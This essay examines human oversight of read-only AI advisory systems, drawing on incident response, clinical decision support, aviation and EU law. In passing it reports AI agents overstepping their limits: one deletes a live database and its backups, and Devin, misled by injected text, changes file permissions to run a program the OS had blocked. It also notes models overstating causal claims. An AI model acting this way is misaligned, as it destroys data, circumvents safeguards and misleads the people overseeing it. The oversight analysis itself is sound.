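# Human oversight of read-only AI advice

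## What read-only advice is and what its reviewer does

Read-only AI advice is the output of an AI system that can look at data but cannot change anything. The system produces findings, recommendations or drafts, which have no effect until a person uses them. For example, such systems mark suspect regions on brain scans for radiologists, warn doctors of dangerous prescriptions, and suggest to engineers why a website has stopped working. The reviewer is the person who has to judge this output before it becomes a decision. This job is more broadly called human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight, written partly in response to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

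Many engineers and firms regard advisory systems as the safe place to learn oversight, because a person can correct a wrong recommendation before it does harm. How safe these systems are depends on how well reviewers detect mistakes and how much harm the missed mistakes cause.

### An outage at night

Suppose an online shop stops taking payments at 2:10 a.m. By the time the on-call engineer has opened her laptop, an AI system with read-only access has checked the server logs, the records of memory and disk use, and recent software changes. It posts a message saying that payments failed because a release at 1:55 used up the database's connections. The message has no effect on the shop's systems until the engineer acts. She can check the same logs, and she may agree with the diagnosis, or notice that the connection errors began at 1:50, before the release, and look for another cause.

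The same software could run under four arrangements:

- **Reading and reporting.** The system gathers the evidence and states what it found, up to and including a likely cause.
- **Recommending.** It also proposes what to do, in this case to roll the release back.
- **Acting after human approval.** The message carries a button, and when the engineer presses it the system performs the rollback itself.
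- **Acting alone.** The system rolls the release back and the engineer learns of it afterwards.

Only reporting and recommending are read-only. (Firms draw finer distinctions, as Google does with its autonomy levels.) A recommendation and a request for approval may look almost the same on the engineer's screen, since both wait for her to agree, but the system's permissions differ. A system that acts after approval has action authority. It holds credentials that can alter the live service, so a single click can put a wrong diagnosis into effect. With a recommendation, the engineer must type the command herself, which gives her another chance to notice that it is wrong, though perhaps not much of one in the middle of the night. If a script executes the recommendation, the system is no longer advisory, whatever permissions the AI itself holds.

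Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions that a machine can take over from a person: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. A designer can automate each to a different degree. Read-only access rules out automating the last of these but doesn't limit the other three. A tool that shows an engineer forty relevant log lines automates much of the gathering and little of the analysis. One that names a single cause has done most of the analysis, and if it also prints a single command, it has come close to making the choice. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. In this case, the engineer who used to look for a cause now judges one that the tool has named.

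Read-only advice goes beyond reading when it names a cause. Logs can show that a release came shortly before a failure, but concluding that the release caused the failure is an inference, and language models draw such inferences too freely when the user wants advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four commercial models six scenarios in which two things occurred together but the evidence could not establish that one caused the other. The models withheld a causal verdict in 91.7% to 100% of trials when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in 6.7% to 18.3% when prompted for practical advice on the same figures. When prompted for a concrete recommendation or a supporting rationale, they did so in one response out of 200. After a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships, they became cautious again in 71.4% to 100% of cases. The scenarios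 concerned companies that had adopted generative AI, so the percentages do not carry over to server logs. Still, the models could state the gap in the evidence when prompted about it but mostly left it out of their advice, so a reviewer who reads only the advice usually won't see it.

### Review as detection

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means collecting enough evidence to tell that something is wrong. Intervening requires authority, skill and a workable way to stop it. The overseer of an autonomous vehicle must do both within moments. For an advisory system, the basic intervention is to leave the advice unused, which the engineer can do without special controls. Her employer can still make this hard, for instance with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Effective oversight therefore depends almost entirely on whether she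 detects the error.

According to Gaube and colleagues, detection requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. In the outage, the engineer must have access to the log lines from ten to two, spot them among thousands of others, and understand that errors which began before the release are evidence that the release didn't cause them. If any of these conditions is not met, the wrong diagnosis goes through, even if she was paying attention.

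In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose studying the reviewer's work with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people tell a signal from background noise. Here the signal is an error in the advice. Each piece of advice is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

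| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is wrong** | Error passed | Error caught |
| **Advice is correct** | Good advice accepted | Good advice rejected |

The catch rate is the share of wrong pieces of advice that the reviewer recognises as wrong. The false rejection rate is the share of correct pieces that she rejects. Neither figure means much without the other, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

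Langer and colleagues accordingly keep two properties of a reviewer apart. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong advice from right. Response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she perceives. Under the theory's standard assumptions sensitivity, written d′, comes from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

where z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models do the overseeing, explains its measures with a catch rate of 99% and a false rejection rate of 58%. That pair gives a d′ of about 2.1. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good advice has a d′ of about 1.9, which is nearly the same. The two differ little in their ability to tell good advice from bad and a great deal in how much doubt it takes to make them refuse. Some refusals in *Beyond Accuracy*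 had nothing to do with evidence against the advice: among the categories for the 934 reasons the models gave for rejecting correct recommendations was one for cases where nothing affirmatively confirmed a criterion.

Published figures need careful reading because researchers use the same labels for opposite things. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a "hit" is an error correctly rejected. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is correct advice accepted, and a "false alarm" is wrong advice accepted, which is a passed error. Its rates also cover only cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's. They leave out cases where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, and in ordinary work those mistakes would very probably pass.

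### Automation bias and complacency

Signal detection theory describes how a reviewer performs but does not explain why a competent one lets an error through. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of error. The engineer commits an error of commission if she rolls back the release because the system advises it, even though the logs on her other screen contradict that advice. She commits an error of omission if she misses a disk that is filling up because the system's message doesn't mention it and she doesn't check.

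An early experiment shows both in a setting close to read-only advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 students who flew simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Some of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response but pressed no buttons. In 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave six directives that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the aid was fallible and the instruments were not. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events.

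On average, the students put the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was really 94%, so blind faith does not explain this well. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it, but the aid also introduced mistakes that unaided students hardly ever made. A reviewer who has an afternoon to check a document is in a better position than these students, who were busy with a joystick and had only ten seconds to react before a gauge returned to normal.

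Complacency is reduced checking of a system because it has usually been right. Researchers typically treated it separately from automation bias until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the two together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found complacency where several tasks compete for a person's attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas Mosier's definition puts both under automation bias. It is simplest to use "complacency" for the drop in checking and "automation bias" for what it can lead to, which is following wrong advice and overlooking what the advice misses.

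Omissions fit badly into the table of four outcomes. When the system fails to mention the full disk, the engineer has no advice to reject, and a catch rate calculated over the advice she received will leave out the miss. An explicit but false all-clear does count as advice, but it may be harder to catch than a false alarm. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), language models audited code for security holes using notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had falsified. False assurances that a safety check was present cut the detection of real holes by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the models looked for the check and found it. These reviewers were models, so the result is only a hint about people, though an alarm also gives a person something to look for, which an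 assurance does not.

### What an error costs

With a price on each outcome, the expected cost of N pieces of advice is

N × [review cost + e × c × R + e × (1 − c) × H + (1 − e) × f × F]

Here e is the error rate of the advice, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. R is the cost of correcting a caught error, H the cost of an error the reviewer passes and F the cost of a false rejection. The firm pays the review cost every time, and good advice that the reviewer accepts adds no other cost.

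Take the error terms alone. A system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 5% are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones. She catches 30 errors and passes 20. If a caught error takes ten minutes to put right and a passed one takes sixty, the caught errors cost 5 hours and the passed errors 20. (At two minutes per recommendation the reviewing itself would take 33 hours, more than both together.)

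The usual defence of advisory systems, that their errors only require corrections, holds only if reviewers catch every error or if H is no larger than R, meaning that a passed error takes no longer to repair than a caught one. Measured catch rates fall well short of 100%, so the defence depends on H. If H is no larger than R, the 50 errors in the example take at most 8 hours and 20 minutes to repair at any catch rate, and the firm could save the expense of a reviewer. Anyone who makes this defence should therefore say how large H is and why.

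H depends on what people do with the advice, so the AI's permissions don't settle it. Suppose the engineer believes the wrong diagnosis and rolls back a harmless release. She can restore it later, but in the meantime the real fault continues and the shop keeps losing sales. If the system had wrongly blamed a corrupted table and she had deleted it, the loss might be permanent. The same wrong sentence in a weekly summary that nobody acts on does almost no harm. If H rises from one hour to ten, the 20 passed errors cause a loss of 200 hours, while the corrections still take 5.

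Even the choice of reviewer depends on H, the time a firm loses to each passed error. Suppose a suspicious reviewer catches 99% of errors and rejects 58% of good advice, while a lenient one catches 60% and rejects 5%, and each false rejection takes ten minutes. If H is one hour, the firm loses about 101 hours per 1,000 recommendations with the suspicious reviewer and about 33 with the lenient one, not counting review time. If H is ten hours, the suspicious reviewer is the better choice, with 105 hours lost against 213. The two reviewers are equally good when H is roughly four and a half hours.

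In medicine, an error the reviewer misses can have far worse consequences than lost working time. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which software alerted participants to prescribing errors but left the prescribing to them. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group without the software. Most of the missed errors were rated serious, and the most severe were potentially lethal.

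## The case for starting with advice

People who want AI systems to start as advisers argue that an error usually does less damage as a recommendation than as an action, so it is better to encounter a system's errors as recommendations first. They need not claim that advice is harmless. Pan makes this case for incident response in *Let the Agent Answer the Page First*. Incident response is the work of the engineer in the 2:10 a.m. outage, and the "page" is the alert that wakes her. Pan criticizes firms that hear of an automatic repair script taking down a live service and then ban all AI from incidents, even AI that can only read.

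### From cheap errors to wider authority

The first argument for starting with advice is that an AI's mistakes do less harm when it has read-only access. When a read-only system is wrong, Pan writes, "an engineer reads a misleading paragraph and discards it". A wrong restart can turn a partial outage into a full one. *The Read-Only Ratchet*, another essay on Pan's website, opens with an AI agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, before anyone could object. The essay also says that the limit on permissions must lie outside the AI. In a 2025 incident, an attacker's planted text led the coding agent Devin to download a program. When the operating system refused to run it, Devin changed the file's permissions and ran it anyway.

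How much this difference matters depends on how much harm a wrong action does. In the earlier example, the system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of good advice. If each wrong action wastes an hour, the firm loses 50 hours when the system acts alone and about 66 with the reviewer, including 33 spent on reviewing. If each wastes ten hours, the firm loses 500 hours without her and about 246 with her. She saves time overall once a wrong action wastes a little over an hour and a half. This assumes that an error she misses does as much harm as an unreviewed wrong action, and it ignores the value of speed. Below that point, an advisory stage is worthwhile only for what people learn from it.

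Reviewers learn from repetition, which is practical only when mistakes do little harm. If a certain kind of mistake occurs once in 200 recommendations, the firm must see about 600 to have a 95% chance of encountering it. At one outage a night, that takes more than a year and a half. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors needs about 1,000 recommendations to have a 95% chance of recognising this kind of mistake. No sensible firm would let an untested system make 1,000 unsupervised repairs to its payment service to learn what mistakes it makes.

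Reviewing takes time, but the reviewer learns how the system fails. The engineer might notice after some months that the tool attributes errors to the latest release whenever there is one, and start checking when the errors began before she reads its conclusion. Pan makes this learning possible by requiring every claim to come with a citation that an engineer can verify in under thirty seconds. Without such citations, she may never discover which of the diagnoses she accepted were wrong.

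The advice stage also leaves a record. Pan wants to use engineers' approvals and rejections as labelled data and as an audit trail to support arguments for or against giving the agent more authority. But Pan collects them on the second rung of the ladder, where the agent already has the authority to act once an engineer clicks "approve". *The Read-Only Ratchet* inserts a "suggest mode" before any write access, and treats an approval rate above 90% as evidence that the agent understands its task. However, an approval rate counts every error that an engineer approves as a success, so a useful record must include what happened afterwards. *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap*, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's account of a meeting of engineers in Bengaluru, calls for a fuller trace covering the inputs, the policies in force, the model version, the explanations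 the agent considered and rejected, the action and the outcome.

With such a record, the firm can widen the system's authority one task at a time. On Pan's third rung, the agent may carry out a short list of repairs unasked, such as clearing a full disk on a machine that stores nothing permanent. Repairs are added to the list based on their record on the rung below, and hard limits apply, such as no more than one machine at a time. Pan also wants explicit grounds for demotion, so that one bad episode does not turn into a permanent ban. *The Read-Only Ratchet* ties promotion to thirty days without anomalies. It adds that a firm may discover during the read-only phase that the agent never needed write access, and can then leave it on the first rung.

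### Google's levels

Google has a ladder of this kind for its own operations. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe in *AI in SRE* how the company uses AI in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large online services running. The ladder's five levels differ in which parts of the work engineers hand over to software.

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Carries out | What gates the step up to this level |
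|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer | – |
| L1, assisted | AI | Engineer | Engineer | Tools for monitoring and investigation exist, and engineers have adopted them |
| L2, partial autonomy | AI | Engineer | AI | Confidence that the system proposes correct actions, and a safe way of carrying them out |
| L3, high autonomy | AI | AI, in well-defined scenarios | AI | Demonstrated precision and reliability, and robust safety controls |
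| L4, full autonomy | AI | AI | AI | Ability to manage a complex incident through several steps to the end |

The advisory stage ends between L1 and L2. Almost everything in the last column concerns the system and its safeguards. Google asks whether engineers have adopted the tools, but no gate depends on how well they detect the tools' mistakes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe L2 partly as a short-lived state that builds people's trust in the safety nets, and they expect evidence of reliability to "overcome human hesitancy" before L3. That is a different aim from Pan's. A period of human approval could make engineers readier to let go without making them any better at objecting. (The authors also doubt that line-by-line human review can keep up with the volume of AI-written code.)

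Google's acting agents also start above the lowest level. They begin at L2, where they prepare a repair and wait for an engineer to approve it. The main one, AI Operator, now works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. To advance in a bounded scenario, an agent must match the right answers at a statistically significant rate on a set of past incidents that engineers have verified. Engineers build this set as they work. When one declares an incident under control, software suggests what fixed it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. Google therefore widens an agent's authority task by task based on a record, but much of that record comes from tests on past incidents rather than from a period in which the agent gave advice.

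The read-only tools run alongside. One of them, AI Alert, intercepts an alert before it reaches a person and spends about two minutes querying monitoring systems, logs, recent changes and the map of which services depend on which. It attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the source data. In the outage at the online shop, such a link would save the engineer from searching for the relevant log lines. The links help her most in checking evidence that the tool selected. If the tool had left out the connection errors from 1:50, every link might support the tool's findings and the diagnosis would still be wrong.

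Another tool adds a hypothesis, a single lead on the likely cause with steps for verifying it. Google compared work with and without the tool in an A/B test and found that the hypotheses alone cut the mean time to mitigate an incident by 10%. That average presumably includes incidents in which the hypothesis was wrong, so any time engineers lost on false leads did not cancel the gain. This modestly supports the claim that wrong advice does little harm. But the figures are Google's own, and they measure speed, not how many wrong hypotheses engineers caught or whether a wrong one ever led someone to make an outage worse.

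Google also reports a cut of roughly 44% for incidents that its AI-built investigation dashboards support. Papapanagiotou and colleagues mention no A/B test behind that number. Engineers can launch repairs directly from these dashboards, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of advice alone.

### Advice in Nairobi's clinics

A clinical study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to measuring errors. It tested AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the care there. The tool reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. When she moves on from a field such as the diagnosis or the medication, it shows a colour. Green means no concern, yellow marks a comment that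 she may open, and red brings up a warning that she must acknowledge. She can then change her decision or keep it. Unlike the engineer in the outage, she decides before the AI comments.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics between January and April 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact figures are less certain than they look.

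Patients did not clearly fare better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. About 60% of patients did not answer, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The clinicians did not start following the advice on their own. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same share as in the comparison group, whose clinicians couldn't see the warnings. Penda made the tool faster and more reliable. It then appointed respected colleagues as champions, coached clinicians individually, praised those who used the tool well, and told each clinician how her share of unresolved warnings compared with her colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among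 clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Over the same period, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 12.7%. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

There is evidence of learning here too. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that drew a red warning at the first attempt fell from 45% to 35%, while in the comparison group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that the clinicians had absorbed the tool's feedback, but that feedback taught them to avoid only the mistakes that the tool flags. Penda's campaign rewarded them for resolving warnings, and its measure counted every ignored warning against the clinician, even if she was right to ignore it. One clinician complained that the tool marked injections red even after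 the notes recorded that the patient could not keep any medicine down. The physicians also found treatment errors in about a third of the visits in which the tool's final rating of the treatment was green. A clinician who had come to rely on green would have no reason to recheck those visits.

In a later randomised trial of the same tool, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues compared 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers, half of whom had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with it and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool as better, and this time visits took about 11 minutes in both groups. The experts also reviewed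 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They considered the clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. In both studies, experts rated the decisions of Penda's clinicians as better with the tool, but neither study establishes that patients recovered more often or that clinicians became good judges of its advice.

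### Recording advice without showing it

In Penda's comparison group, AI Consult read the records and logged warnings, but the clinicians never saw the warnings. Medical researchers call this a silent trial, and some want every model to go through one before any clinician sees its output.

*The silent trial* describes a model that researchers built to predict obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney behind a blockage, in infants. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on the original data. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.) In a silent trial on new patients, it scored 0.50. The researchers traced the failure to shifts in the infants' ages, which kidney was affected and the format of the images. After they corrected for these, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two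 further silent datasets. If the first version had been released as advice, clinicians would have spent the advisory stage learning to supervise a model that did no better than guessing.

Hiding a model's predictions from clinicians also prevents the predictions from changing the outcomes they are tested against. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at the children's hospital GOSH logged a model's predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months, without showing them to clinicians, and compared them with how long the children actually stayed. If doctors can see the predictions, they might keep a child in longer because the model predicted a long stay, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

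A silent trial gives reviewers no practice, because they have nothing to accept or reject. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* therefore puts silent evaluation first and leaves automation bias and overrides to later studies in which clinicians see the output. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy such models, describes silent evaluation as variable and not yet standardised.

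A silent trial already allows low-stakes errors, repeated testing and a record, and arguably does so better than visible advice. The advice-first case for showing the advice therefore depends on whether the benefits of helping people now and teaching them to review outweigh the risks. The help can be considerable. A young adult with chest pain and a racing heart died after a visit in Penda's comparison group. AI Consult had generated several red warnings about the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but nobody could see them. Korom and colleagues judged that the warnings might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them.

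### The order in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also puts assistance first. Its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) distinguishes assistance to people (Level 1), teaming between people and AI (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). EASA expected the first approvals at Level 1 in 2025, more automated systems around 2035, and advanced automation gradually between 2035 and 2050.

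The resemblance to Pan's ladder is partly superficial. EASA calls the 2035 date a prediction based on industry expectations, not a formal target. The levels sort products, and an application's level and criticality together determine how much guidance applies to it. A system doesn't have to pass through the levels in order, and EASA notes that drone makers in particular are pushing to reach the last step sooner. Without waiting for experience at Level 2, EASA has already released draft guidance for comment on Level 3, advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent. So aviation supports the view that assistance is the natural place to begin, but it doesn't show that a period of assistance qualifies a particular system, or its supervisors, for the next level.

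EASA (2026) is stricter than Pan about the consequences of errors, and its proposal would not exempt a system just because it is advisory. Under the proposal, a tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should have to qualify, to a standard that matches the risk.

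### What the argument assumes

The advice-first argument needs three things to be true:

- Reviewers notice the errors. CNCF warns that an agent working from fragmented information fails plausibly, with "the kind of error that survives review". In *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used an AI adviser in 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. Some clinicians may have planned the same treatment anyway, but in those cases too the review let it through.
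- The errors that reviewers miss stay cheap. Pan counts the attention that a misleading paragraph takes up, but not the cost of acting on it.
- The skill carries over. At L1 the engineer judges a diagnosis, and if she doubts it she can simply leave it alone. At L3 she may have to notice that a repair already in progress is the wrong one, and stop it in time. She could spend a year reviewing advice without once having to do that.

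## The case against treating advice as harmless

Critics of the advice-first argument doubt both that reviewers notice errors and that missed errors do little harm. Some argue that reviewers often approve advice without really judging it. Others point to people outside the firm, such as loan applicants and crime suspects, who suffer when somebody follows wrong advice.

### Review as a formality

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken:

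- Two concern the technology: that a system will only meet the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand control to a person in unusual cases.
- Seven concern how people and machines work together: that automation doesn't influence human judgment, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that this person has the authority to decide, that people and machines do better together, that the person has a workable way to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight makes up for the system's defects.
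- Three concern the supervisors themselves: that they know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that they intend to protect the people affected.

The EDPS gives an example from Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser might therefore have left a category in place despite seeing that it was wrong. Several of the EDPS's other examples, such as a Tesla that hit a truck and the Boeing 737 MAX, involve machines that act and have little bearing on advice.

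Reviewers have little reason to object to a wrong answer when their employer benefits from it. Between 2016 and 2019, software in Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but management rewarded volume, so many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS also cites experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

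The EDPS chose cases in which oversight had failed, so they illustrate how it fails, but experiments are needed to measure how often.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) make a similar complaint about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves. They argue that a person can step in effectively only if she knows what the agent can and cannot do, can observe its work, and has real control over it. Builders often supply a pause button or an approval prompt instead, because these are easier to make than a usable account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh fear that users then become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped.

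They write about agents that act, but one of their best examples is an analysis that a read-only system could have produced. Researchers at a computational biology lab asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the test. The researchers found the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer. A reviewer who checked only the number would have approved a method that could fail on the next batch of flies.

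Checking the method takes time, however. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read. Pan's rule that an engineer should be able to verify each citation in under thirty seconds avoids this much reading, but it wouldn't have exposed the fruit-fly mistake, because the data the agent used were real.

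### Oversight as a justification for weak systems

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight does damage beyond wasting the reviewer's time when it is only a formality, because the promise of oversight leads governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject.

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". An agency can get around the first kind of rule by adding someone who clicks "approve". Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green finds that they mostly don't. They follow wrong advice and often override advice in the wrong cases. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release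 defendants before trial, which led to more detention. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. None of the seven documents that require "meaningful" involvement defines a standard for it.

Green mentions some evidence that people can catch an algorithm's errors. In an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. He still concludes that oversight policies depend on an ability most people have not shown.

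Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court allowed judges to consult the score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular. The score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no point in consulting it if it may not change any.

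Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public became concerned, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that a person would review. Green argues that such language lets an agency take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame the reviewer for its failures.

His survey gives another reason to distrust approval rates as evidence that a system is good. Green cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A regulator could therefore take a 95% approval rate as a sign that nobody is really deciding, even if an engineer presents it as proof of a good system. Green doesn't want reviewers to override more often just to show that they are paying attention, since many of their overrides would be mistakes.

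Green argues that if the Wisconsin court would not allow COMPAS without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight. This goes too far as a general rule. In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors roughly halves the firm's loss when each wrong action wastes ten hours, so a firm could sensibly decide to run that system only with her review. But it would need to know that she catches 60%, and Green proposes a similar requirement for agencies. He wants them to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before they use it.

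### Choices the reviewer never sees

Even a careful reviewer judges only what the system shows her. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each makes the final choice, but the system has already ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default.

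Bader offers no measurements, but a simple example supports his argument. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and 20 of them are suitable. The system shortlists ten, eight of whom are suitable. The recruiter rejects the two unsuitable candidates, so she catches every error on the shortlist. But the other twelve suitable applicants have still lost their chance. She can't find these errors of omission by checking the shortlist more carefully, because she never sees those applicants' names.

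The EDPS describes a similar influence on police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using software that rated a suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still decided whether a suspect went into custody or a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the rating. When people rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it were operating on its own. It presents this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

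### The SCHUFA ruling

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

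The SCHUFA case turned on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA produced the score, but a lender made the refusal. On a narrow reading of the article, the score was only preparation for the lender's decision. Any supplier of an advisory system could make the same argument.

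The judges rejected this reading. They held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score, and no one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. Whether the score significantly affected OQ depended on how lenders used it. The German court that referred the case had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, and had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that when a lender draws strongly on a score, the agency makes an automated decision by producing it.

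The CJEU also worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender, which generally doesn't know that logic, could not explain it either. Under the ruling, such scoring is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

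Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. The CJEU therefore did not need to decide how closely a lender must follow a score before Article 22 applies. Following the score in "almost all cases" is enough, but it is unclear whether following it in 70% of cases would be.

The SCHUFA ruling protects individuals from certain uses of their personal data, so it doesn't apply to diagnosing a faulty database. But its reasoning is a problem for the view that a system is harmless because it only advises. SCHUFA could not refuse a loan, yet the court treated its score as a decision because of what lenders did with it. The score's accuracy played no part in that conclusion.

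### Advice under the AI Act and FDA rules

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act even when a person makes the final decision. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, study one example, software that scores job applicants and draws up a shortlist for a recruiter. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the supplier has to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, among others.

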